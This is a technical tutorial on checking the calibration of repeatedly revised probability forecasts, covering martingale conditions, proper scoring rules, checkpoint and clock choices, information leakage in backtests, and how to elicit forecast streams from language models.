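# Checking the calibration of probability forecasts that are continuously revised

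## What calibration means when a forecast keeps changing

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is before its outcome is known. Many forecasters revise this number repeatedly. The US National Hurricane Center issues new wind probabilities every six hours during a storm, election modellers update the chance of a Senate majority week by week, and the sports network ESPN changes its published win probability at nearly every score, foul and change of possession in a basketball game. Language models can also revise their forecasts over time, whether about next month's news or about whether they will finish their current task.

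Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 of them should happen. Statisticians have checked this for decades for single forecasts of each event. Repeated forecasts of one event have had far less attention. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, knew of no earlier work on evaluating them, and Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, still found little discussion of their calibration. Repeated forecasts are awkward to check because they all refer to the same event, which has only one outcome. They should also be consistent with one another, as well as with the outcome.

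People act on such forecasts, often at a threshold, so errors in them affect decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of cardiovascular risk that other researchers compared on 2 million British patients. The models separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20 per cent, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

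### One event, or a new event each day

"The forecast went up" can mean two different things. Regnier illustrates both with the Hurricane Center's forecasts for New York City before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In the table below, the middle column gives the chance of winds above 34 knots in the 24 hours from 8 am on 29 October. The last column gives the chance of such winds in the 24-hour period starting two days after the date of issue.

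| Issued | Chance for 29 October | Chance for two days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | 0.14 | below 0.01 (for 27 October) |
| 26 October | 0.31 | 0.06 (for 28 October) |
| 27 October | 0.42 | 0.42 (for 29 October) |
| 28 October | 0.80 | below 0.01 (for 30 October) |
| 29 October | 0.92 | below 0.01 (for 31 October) |

The winds came on the 29th. In the middle column, the forecasters revised their probability for one event four times, upward each time. The last column, which forecasters call a rolling forecast, contains no revisions. Each entry is for a different day, so the fall from 0.42 to below 0.01 compares one day's weather with another's. Each entry also has its own outcome, so a season of daily forecasts yields a season of outcomes to check them against. Most of the standard methods assume data of this kind, but the five entries in the middle column share a single outcome.

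In the fixed case, a *question* is one fixed event whose outcome, Y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A *forecast stream* is the sequence of probabilities that a forecaster states for a question, and a *revision* is the change from one probability to the next. A *checkpoint* is a moment when someone records the current probability for checking. The *lead time* of a forecast is the time left until the question resolves, meaning its outcome becomes known.

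### A stream whose right values are known

Nobody can say what the right probability in a hurricane forecast was on 27 October, so it helps to use a question whose probability we can find by counting outcomes, such as whether a majority of five fair coin tosses will be heads.

Before the first of five tosses, the probability that most will be heads is 0.5, by symmetry. Suppose the first toss is a head. At least two of the remaining four must then be heads, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely continuations, so the forecast rises to 11/16 = 0.6875. After a second head, only three more tails would prevent a majority of heads, so the forecast is 7/8 = 0.875. If the third toss is a tail, at least one of the last two must be a head, and the forecast falls to 0.75. Another tail returns the forecast to 0.5, because the score is tied with one toss left.

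| Tosses so far | Exact forecast | Next forecast if a head follows | Next forecast if a tail follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 |
| H | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| H H | 0.875 | 1 | 0.75 |
| H H T | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| H H T T | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Every forecast in this stream is exactly right, although the rise to 0.875 and the return to the starting value could look like overreaction to someone who saw only the numbers. In each row, the exact forecast is the average of the two entries to its right. This property is not specific to coin tossing, and much of what one can check about a stream depends on it.

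### Calibrated is not the same as informative

A forecast with stated probability p is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | p = r) = r for every value r that the forecaster uses. In other words, among the questions that received the probability r, a fraction r turn out yes. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) separates calibration from skill with the example of New York City, where it rains on about 33.1 per cent of days. A forecaster who states 33.1 per cent every morning will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster who correctly gives 1 to every rainy day and 0 to every dry day will also be calibrated, and far more useful. In the coin example, a forecaster who looks away and repeats 0.5 through all five tosses is calibrated at every moment. Anyone who already knows the overall frequency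 of an event, its base rate, learns nothing from such a forecast.

To reward information along with calibration one needs a score. The most common is the Brier score, (p − Y)², the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and over many questions one takes the average. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. To see why it works, let q be the chance that the forecaster really believes in. The score the forecaster expects from stating p is

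q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

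Plausible alternatives lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between p and Y. After one head in the coin example, an honest forecast of 0.6875 has an expected penalty of about 0.43, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of about 0.31, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. Trading profit has a related defect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score partly because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, even if its predictions are poor.

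Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score. After one head, the correct probability is 0.6875, and stating it gives an expected score of about 0.215. Stating 0.9 instead gives 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 expected for the forecaster who ignored the flip and stayed at 0.5.

### Three conditions of rising strength

For a stream, "calibrated" can mean at least three things.

The mildest condition is *calibration-in-the-large*, which requires the average stated probability to equal the overall frequency of the event. Van Calster and colleagues place it lowest of four increasingly strict levels for medical risk models. The signed gap is the average probability minus the observed frequency, so it is positive when the forecaster overpredicts. Calibration-in-the-large is worth checking first because it needs the least data, but it is also easy to meet by luck. An excitable forecaster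 might give a majority of heads a probability of 0.9 whenever the first of the five tosses is a head and 0.1 whenever it is a tail. The average forecast and the frequency of a majority of heads are both 0.5, so the signed gap is zero. But a majority of heads occurs in only 68.75 per cent of the cases forecast at 0.9 and in 31.25 per cent of those forecast at 0.1, and the two errors cancel in the average.

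A stricter condition is *calibration at each stated value at each moment*. Let pₜ be the probability stated at checkpoint t. Then P(Y = 1 | pₜ = r) = r must hold for every value r, and for each t separately. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, also require calibration at each checkpoint separately in their definition for language models that carry out long tasks. If all the checkpoints are pooled, underconfidence early in the task can offset overconfidence later and conceal both. Averaging over the values shows that calibration at each value implies calibration-in-the-large. The coin forecaster with 0.9 and 0.1 shows that the reverse fails. For a single forecast of a yes-or-no event, calibration at each value is about as strict as a condition based only on the forecast and the outcome can be. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*,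 compare the many definitions in use and find that many of the weaker ones are equivalent to this one when there are two possible outcomes.

A stream offers more to look at than one forecast and one outcome, and so it allows a stronger demand. Let Iₜ stand for all the information available at moment t. *Sequential calibration* requires

pₜ = P(Y = 1 | Iₜ) at every t.

Yeh and colleagues take this quantity as the target of a live win probability, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, use it as their ideal for ESPN's feeds. The exact coin forecasts satisfy it. Two lines show what it entails for the revisions, where E[ · | Iₜ] means the average over everything that may happen next, given what is known at t:

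E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[P(Y = 1 | Iₜ₊₁) | Iₜ] = P(Y = 1 | Iₜ) = pₜ

and, once the outcome is part of the information, p = P(Y = 1 | Y) = Y.

The middle step of the first line averages the chance of the event over everything one might learn next, and that average must equal the current chance. This step assumes that whatever was known at t is still known at t + 1. A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value. A sequentially calibrated stream is thus a martingale that ends at 1 or 0, which is why each coin forecast was the average of its two possible successors.

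Denain and Steinhardt illustrate the intuition in *Beliefs Across Time* with a forecast of rain on Friday. Suppose a forecaster says 50 per cent every Monday, then, after the television forecast, moves to 60 per cent on half of the Tuesdays and to 40 per cent on the other half. These forecasts can all be calibrated. If the forecaster said 55 per cent on Mondays instead, they could not all be calibrated, because the Tuesday forecasts would still average 50 per cent. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability tomorrow has a reason to raise today's.

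Forecasts can be calibrated at each moment and still be revised in predictable ways. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions have a 0.7 chance of coming out yes and the other half have a 0.3 chance. On the first day the forecaster gives each question its correct probability. On the second day the forecaster loses the information that separated the two groups and states 0.5 for every question. The first day's forecasts are calibrated, and so are the second day's, because half of all the questions come out yes. But anyone who has read the first day's forecasts can predict every revision, since each 0.7 will fall by 0.2 and each 0.3 will rise by 0.2. The questions that went from 0.7 to 0.5 still come out yes 70 per cent of the time, so 0.5 was not their chance given what the forecaster had known on the first day.

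This forecaster's average Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, which could reveal the problem, but Regnier constructed a subtler case. The early forecast is 0.6 or 0.4, and the later one is 0.8 or 0.2. All four values are calibrated, and the Brier score improves from 0.240 to 0.160. Yet the later forecast averages 0.44 after an early 0.6 and 0.469 after an early 0.4, so the higher early forecast is followed, on average, by the lower later one. The later forecast also omits information contained in the early one. When 0.6 is followed by 0.8 the event always happens, and a reader who combines both forecasts can reduce the later score to 0.149. Regnier compares this system with a second one that has exactly the same calibration and scores at each moment, but whose revisions are unpredictable, as they should be. Checks that examine each moment separately cannot distinguish the two systems.

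The weak point of sequential calibration is its reliance on "all the information available", which nobody can list outside coin tossing. Wilkinson and Ferro therefore distinguish a stream that is right given everything the forecaster could have known from one that is right given only the forecaster's own earlier forecasts. They prove that a stream meets the second condition exactly when, with the outcome added at the end, it is a martingale with respect to its own past. Suppose a forecaster watches the first coin toss, states 0.6875 or 0.3125, and repeats that number to the end. This stream meets the second condition, since it is calibrated at every moment and its revisions, all zero, are impossible to exploit. It fails the first only because the forecaster ignored the later tosses. Predictable revisions therefore prove that something is wrong, but their absence doesn't show how much information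 the forecaster missed. Van Calster and colleagues call their own strictest level of calibration, a correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics, utopian. In practice, one tests sequential calibration against particular pieces of information, and the earlier forecasts are the easiest to obtain.

### Asking a language model for a stream

One can get a forecast stream from a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly, each time with only the information available at that moment. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) did this with 330 questions about world events that resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026. The models worked through a replay of the news, day by day from 24 December 2025, with a search tool limited to material available by the simulated date. They could revise any open forecast before moving to the next day. In early runs, models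 from DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the date without revising them, until the researchers added prompts that encouraged updates. Like the forecasts of the coin forecaster who stopped watching after one toss, such a stream contains no faulty revisions, but it reflects none of the news from the three months that followed.

A model may also forecast whether its own attempt at a task will succeed. Each step is then a checkpoint, and the outcome arrives when the attempt ends. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates confidence that the whole attempt will succeed from confidence that the current decision is correct, which earlier training methods had targeted. Only the first is a stream of forecasts about one fixed event. Unlike with a forecast of the news, the model's next actions help determine the outcome, but the same definitions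 apply, with the history of the attempt so far as the information.

We can also ask a language model the coin question, one toss at a time, and immediately compare each answer with the exact probability. For real questions, we have only outcomes and revisions to work from, and the right check depends on what we suspect is wrong with the series of forecasts.

| What one wants to know | Check |
|---|---|
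| Do the events given 0.7 at a certain moment happen 70 per cent of the time? | A reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability at one checkpoint |
| Could the gap be chance, given many forecasts but few questions? | A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions with all their forecasts |
| Does the error change as resolution approaches? | A calibration surface, which extends the reliability diagram over time |
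| Is there already enough evidence against the forecaster, with outcomes still coming in? | A sequential test |
| Can one predict the revisions, or are they too large for the news behind them? | Tests of the martingale property |
| Do forecasts that once reached 0.95 fail too often? | Tests built for peaks and first crossings |
| Which of two forecasters is better? | A proper scoring rule, averaged over the questions |

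Most of these tests require known outcomes, but tests of the revisions can be run earlier. Denain and Steinhardt recommend them for deciding how much to trust a forecasting platform before its questions resolve.

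## Recording the forecasts so that they can be checked

All of these checks start from a file of recorded forecasts and outcomes. Before computing anything, the analyst has to decide when to sample the forecasts, how to fill gaps in the record and which questions to include. A careless choice can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look biased.

### The clock

To pool forecasts from different questions, one has to decide which moments correspond. One can count forward from the start, in days or steps, or back from a deadline that was known in advance. One can also divide the elapsed time, t, by the time the question eventually took, T, so that every question runs from 0 to 1.

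Recording time as a fraction of a question's total length, T, causes no problems when the rules fix T beforehand. Yeh and colleagues measured time in a basketball game as a share of the 48 minutes of regulation play and cut off any overtime, which occurred in slightly less than 10 per cent of games. But many questions can end early, so nobody knows T until they resolve, and T often depends on the answer.

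Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening on Monday and, if it does not happen then, a 50 per cent chance of happening on Tuesday. The question is whether it will happen by Tuesday night. On Monday morning the correct forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the event has not happened by Tuesday morning, the correct forecast is then 0.5. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives these forecasts for 1,000 such questions. On average, 500 of the events happen on Monday, 250 happen on Tuesday and 250 never happen.

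| Forecasts selected | Number | Stated probability | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All made on Monday morning | 1,000 | 0.75 | 75% |
| All made on Tuesday morning | 500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Last before resolution, made on Monday | 500 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Last before resolution, made on Tuesday | 500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Made halfway through the question's life | 500 | 0.75 | 50% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated when forecasts are compared by calendar date, but looks underconfident when only the last forecast before resolution is used. The last forecasts at 0.75 come true every time, because a question can resolve on Monday only if the event happens. The average last forecast is therefore 0.625, while the event happens in 75 per cent of cases. The forecaster looks overconfident in the bottom row, because only the questions that lasted two days have a halfway point, and half of those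 resolved no.

A sequentially calibrated forecast at time t equals P(Y = 1 | Iₜ), where Iₜ is the information available at t. Choosing forecasts by t/T, or by the time left until the actual resolution at T, compares them with P(Y = 1 | Iₜ, T) instead, even though T was not yet known at time t. A checkpoint is safe if an observer could have recognised it when it arrived.

Lin and colleagues found this problem in the records of a language model that answered questions by looking up documents, with a limit of six steps. The model succeeded in 77.1 per cent of the runs that ended after three steps and in 13.3 per cent of those that reached the limit. Its forecasts at the first step were too low on average, but when forecasts were sorted by t/T, the fraction of the run completed, those in the first quarter were too high. The first forecast in a three-step run comes a third of the way through,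 so the first quarter held only the opening forecasts of longer runs, which failed unusually often.

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of clock. It assembles the records of 3.29 million markets on Polymarket, a site where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. For basketball games, it takes prices 24, 6 and 1 hours before the scheduled start, which a trader could have done at the time. To test models that predict how a market will resolve, it takes the first 20 per cent of trading, the first 50 per cent, and the point 24 hours before settlement, all of which require knowing when the market ended.

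Markets can also stay open after the outcome is known. The research note *election eve methodology* criticises a 2025 comparison of prediction markets for using the last price before resolution as the forecast, since traders may already know the result by then. The records therefore need a separate entry for when the outcome became public.

Some evaluations of hospital alarms for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, make a similar error. They use the highest prediction in a window just before onset for patients who developed sepsis, but predictions from the whole stay for everyone else. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, this tends to inflate measured performance, partly because false alarms before the window are not counted.

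With a safe clock, some questions will resolve before a checkpoint. One can leave them out of that checkpoint or enter them as forecasts of 1 or 0. A calibrated forecaster stays calibrated either way, but entering them improves the score even though no forecast has improved. In the two-day example, entering the 500 settled questions as forecasts of 1 on Tuesday would halve the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125.

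### The checkpoints

The simplest checkpoints are fixed in advance, such as noon every day or every fifth step. Lin and colleagues also accept other rules for choosing checkpoints, if the rules don't depend on the forecaster being tested. Dependence on the forecaster is most dangerous when the forecast determines whether there will be an outcome at all, as when an operator abandons a task because the stated chance of success is low.

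The coin question from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose someone abandons every run whose forecast falls below 0.4 after the first toss. These are the runs that start with a tail, which lowers the forecast to 0.3125. If the abandoned runs count as failures, none of the forecasts at 0.3125 come true, and only about 34 per cent of the opening forecasts at 0.5 do. If the abandoned runs are left out, 68.75 per cent of the opening forecasts come true. The forecasts are exactly right, but they look too high in the first case and too low in the second. Lin and colleagues advise switching off the stopping rule during evaluation or correcting for the selection. The first option means recording the low forecast and letting the run continue.

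Many systems log a forecast only when it changes. ESPN's feed works roughly like this, and a typical game produces 460 to 480 entries. If every entry counts equally, questions with many updates dominate the average. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated on 90 questions with two entries each, but 0.2 too high on 10 questions with 42 entries each. The signed gap between forecasts and outcomes is 0.14 averaged over entries and 0.02 averaged over questions. Reading the forecasts at fixed times avoids this problem. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, does something similar by counting only each forecaster's last update of the day (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*).

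A fixed checkpoint will often fall between two entries. An analyst can carry the last forecast forward or interpolate linearly between the two. Yeh and colleagues interpolated, but this uses the next forecast before anyone has made it. Halfway between the start and the first coin toss, interpolation gives 0.594 if the toss is going to be a head and 0.406 if it is going to be a tail. The forecasts at 0.594 come true 68.75 per cent of the time, so an exact forecaster appears underconfident. Carrying 0.5 forward correctly shows the forecaster as calibrated. In the basketball data the error is probably small, because the average gap between entries was about nine seconds. With daily forecasts of the news, interpolation would let the next day's news affect the value recorded for the night before.

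A forecast carried forward can be stale, but it is what a reader would have seen at that moment. If the file also records the forecast's age, one can check fresh and old forecasts separately.

When the forecasts come from a market, one must also choose which price to record. Jia and colleagues used the average price of all trades up to the checkpoint, weighted by trade size. Averaging makes the recorded forecast steadier in thinly traded markets, but it also makes it lag behind the current price. If the price jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 and stays there, the average keeps moving towards 0.7 as new trades enter, so its revisions are predictable. To test revisions, one should therefore record the latest price as well.

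### Getting the number out of a language model

A language model has no published feed of forecasts, so someone has to ask it for them, and how they ask partly determines the forecasts it gives.

A researcher can either start a fresh prompt at every checkpoint or continue one conversation. A fresh prompt contains the question, the date and whatever material the researcher supplies. It keeps the model from anchoring on its earlier forecasts, but it may also lose information. If Tuesday's search fails to return an article that the model read on Monday, the forecast can move simply because the article is missing. The martingale property then no longer has to hold, and a violation may be partly due to the design of the test. A continuing conversation keeps the old material until it outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. It also includes the model's earlier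 forecasts. These are legitimate information, but the model might stay close to them for consistency, which would make its series of forecasts smoother than the news justifies.

A compromise is to use a fresh prompt that contains all the earlier material, with or without the previous forecast. Running both versions on a sample of questions shows how much including the previous forecast affects the new one. The main test should use whichever setup people will use in practice.

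Asking a model for a forecast during a task can also affect the outcome. Lin and colleagues added the forecast as an extra line in the model's output at each step, so it became part of the model's input at later steps. Copying the history into a separate conversation and asking for the forecast there avoids this. The record should also show whether the forecast was made before or after the model chose its next action, since a later forecast is based on more information.

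*Sampling temperature* controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give nearly the same number. At higher settings, the answers vary more. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6 and the model gives 0.5 or 0.7 at random. The event happens 60 per cent of the time after either answer, so the 0.7s look overconfident. If no news arrives, a forecast of 0.7 is followed on average by one of 0.6, and this reversal can make the forecasts fail a test of their revisions. The random variation also adds its variance, here 0.01, to the expected Brier score. Averaging four independent samples reduces that to 0.0025.

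Averaging four sampled forecasts produces a different forecaster from using a single sample, so the choice should match the intended use, and the file should keep all four samples. Repeated forecasts from one point in a task also differ from repeated attempts at the task. Lin and colleagues had a model attempt each of 134 simulated household-chore games about four times, at a temperature of 0.5. Each attempt had its own actions and outcome, whereas four forecasts from the same point in one attempt share one outcome.

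Rounding to the nearest tenth changes a forecast by at most 0.05, which, by the formula in the previous section, adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. It distorts the record of revisions more. A belief that rises from 0.62 to 0.64 to 0.66 is recorded as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, which hides the first revision and exaggerates the second. Rounding to whole percentages is finer but still turns a probability of 0.004 into 0. If the event then occurs, a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is infinite.

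A model sometimes fails to return a usable number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 at each step and replaces a missing or malformed answer with 0.5. In one experiment on a simulated shopping site, the untrained model gave a readable number only 8 per cent of the time, so the other 92 per cent of its recorded forecasts were the default 0.5. Its forecasts ranked successful attempts above failed ones with a probability of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. Two training runs that never learned the format scored exactly 0.500, as any constant forecast must. Neither result can show whether the model could predict its own success.

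In a stream of forecasts, replacing a missing answer with a default such as 0.5 also creates false revisions. A model that answers 0.8, then gives no answer, then answers 0.8 again appears to lose confidence and regain it. Missing answers should therefore stay missing in the file. An analyst can carry the last value forward later, and should report how often this was necessary.

Dropping the failures can also skew the results if they are more common on some questions than on others. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models resolved Polymarket questions without giving them a search tool. In the later of the two periods studied, one model had 1,152 usable answers and each of the others had 1,501 or 1,502. To compare two models, they used only the questions both had answered.

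### Questions whose outcomes are already known

The cleanest test is to forecast future events and wait for them to resolve. Because this can take months or years, researchers often use a *backtest*, in which the model receives only material from before some past date and forecasts events that have since resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways that information from after that date can leak into a backtest.

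The choice of questions alone can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. In the two-day example, a download of every question resolved by Monday night would contain 500 questions with forecasts of 0.75, all of which resolved yes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found this effect in data from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Of 2,018 resolved questions collected in August 2024, only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, at given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Keeping only questions whose scheduled date has passed, including those that resolved early, avoids this bias.

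Forecasts with long horizons can take decades to check. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and Lehmann sees no clean way to check them before 2038. Separate probabilities for each year would have allowed earlier checks.

The same selection can reveal the answer to a model. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model with information that the test is taking place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can deduce that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10 per cent in another had resolved early in this way. Like Lehmann, they recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

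Writing questions afterwards from news reports introduces another bias, because newspapers report what happened. One dataset includes the question of whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand.

Better selection can remove these faults in the records, but it cannot recover the probabilities forecasters believed if they stated different ones. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that events without a fixed date can lead them to do so. If a forecaster is paid when the question resolves and prefers money sooner, an early yes carries more weight than a later no. In the two-day example, a forecaster who values Monday's payment 10 per cent more than Tuesday's does best by stating 0.762 instead of 0.75. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence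 of such behaviour in data from a forecasting tournament.

Training data can also leak outcomes to a model. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues treat it only as a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a summit in mid-November 2023 after a prompt stated that its cutoff was November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the visit. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could have learned in training.

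Li and colleagues' "post-cutoff" group starts with questions that resolved on 30 June 2025, but their own table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models (July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026). Those models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. For a stream of forecasts, the first checkpoint also has to fall after the model's cutoff, not only the resolution. If a question opens in January and resolves in June, a model trained on news up to March has not seen the outcome, but its "January" forecast may draw on two months of later events.

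Telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models cannot reliably judge when their own knowledge dates from. The paper's alternative is to split the model's reasoning into individual claims, check the date of each, and have the model rewrite the forecast using only the claims that pass.

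Search tools also leak later information, even when their results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for 393 resolved questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others had a sidebar linking to recent news. A long chronology with no mention of a war could also reveal that there had been none.

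El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model these pages for 93 questions on which an answer had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that pointed strongly to the answer or gave it away. The same model had sorted the pages by how severely they leaked the answer, so its misreadings could affect both the sorting and the forecasts, but the difference is too large to ignore. The researchers recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web.

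Filtering the results by date reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. In an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed the date filter of *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, 137 (1.37 per cent) stated later facts. A stream draws on many searches, and if leaks were independent, one that used 50 results would have about an even chance of containing at least one leak.

Some material from before the date is also worth noting, such as prediction market prices. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model with access to a prediction market can copy its price. This is fair if the model will have the same access in use, but checking the stream of forecasts then mostly measures the market's calibration.

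Any method that learns from part of the data, such as a formula that corrects a model's overconfidence, must be tested on different questions, not just different forecasts. Jia and colleagues had forecasts from 120 markets at three checkpoints each. They kept each market's three forecasts together when they split the data into 84 markets for training, 18 for choosing between models and 18 for the final test. If they had assigned the 360 forecasts at random, with 70 per cent going to training, about 91 per cent of the remaining forecasts would have shared a market, and therefore an outcome, with one in the training set. Related questions should also be kept in the same part of the data. For example, Polymarket listed the 2024 US presidential election as a separate yes-or-no market for each candidate, and the result of one largely settles the others.

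### What to store for each forecast

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Question identifier, exact wording and resolution rules | Joins the forecasts that share an outcome |
| Group of related questions | Keeps linked events in the same part of the data |
| Opening time and scheduled deadline | Supplies a clock that does not use the future |
| Times of the event, of its becoming public and of resolution; outcome | Separates forecasts from reports of a known result |
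| Checkpoint rule, planned time and actual time of the forecast | Shows the age of a carried value |
| Step number and step limit, for tasks | Replaces t/T |
| Raw answer, extracted probability and reason for any failure | Keeps missing answers distinct from 0.5 |
| Model version, release date and stated knowledge cutoff | Limits what the model can remember |
| Full prompt, temperature and sample number | Allows a repeat, and an estimate of the scatter |
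| Earlier forecasts and market prices visible to the model | Reveals anchoring and copying |
| Information cutoff and saved copies of all retrieved pages | Permits a later search for leaks |
| Whether the forecast could stop or change the run | Identifies outcomes that the forecast influenced |
| Training, selection or test set | Confirms that no question appears in two |

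## Checking calibration at a single moment

The simplest check uses one forecast per question, taken at the same safe checkpoint, such as noon on the seventh day after each question opened. Each forecast then has its own outcome. If the questions are also unrelated, standard statistical tools for independent observations apply. Those tools would not apply if several revisions of one forecast were counted separately.

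### Testing the signed gap

For n questions, the signed gap is the average of pᵢ − Yᵢ. If the forecasts are calibrated, each outcome behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with chance pᵢ, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variances of independent outcomes add up, so the standard error of the gap, the typical size of its chance variation, is

SE = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z value. For a calibrated forecaster, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time.

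Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.70 on each of 200 questions and 126 of the events happen. The gap is 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07, the standard error is 0.032 and z is 2.16. A calibrated forecaster would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time. This standard error assumes the forecaster is calibrated, which is appropriate for the test. A confidence interval for the actual gap instead uses the standard deviation of the differences pᵢ − Yᵢ, divided by √n.

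Some gaps are so large that they hardly need a test. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of solving 87 open problems in geometric analysis with its results. The stated chances averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9. That is a gap of 0.51, while the standard error for 87 questions cannot exceed 0.054. The paper puts the probability of nine or fewer solutions at about 10⁻²⁴ if the stated chances were right and the outcomes were independent. That probability is too small because the outcomes were not quite independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. But such links could not plausibly produce a gap of 0.51.

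A gap of zero proves much less, as the coin forecaster who said 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail showed. A weighted version of the test can catch such errors. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, describe a general form due to Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid, in which the analyst gives each question a weight wᵢ that does not depend on its outcome:

z = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

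Equal weights give the test of the signed gap again, with the sign reversed. The weights 1 − 2pᵢ give a test that David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, which compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score that the forecasts themselves imply. The two are the same because, when Y is 0 or 1,

(Y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(Y − p).

If the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 were calibrated, their average Brier score would be 0.09, but in the long run it is 0.26. After 20 questions, the expected z is about 3.2. The test can't detect miscalibration in forecasts of exactly 0.5, because it gives them zero weight.

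Lai and colleagues object that perfect calibration is an unrealistic standard. No real forecaster meets it exactly, so every forecaster will fail a test of it given enough questions, and we learn little from that failure about how good the forecasts are. An analyst should therefore report the size of the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, with its confidence interval, along with any test.

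### The recalibration slope and intercept

To measure whether forecasts are too extreme, one can fit the straight line that David Cox proposed in 1958:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + b · ln[p/(1 − p)].

Here p is the stated probability and P is the chance of the event given that statement. The logarithms are *log-odds*, which are zero at a probability of 0.5, fall without limit as the probability approaches 0, and rise without limit as it approaches 1. Logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts estimates the intercept a and the slope b. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1.

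A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The forecaster who said 0.9 or 0.1 should have said 0.6875 or 0.3125 respectively, which gives a slope of 0.36.

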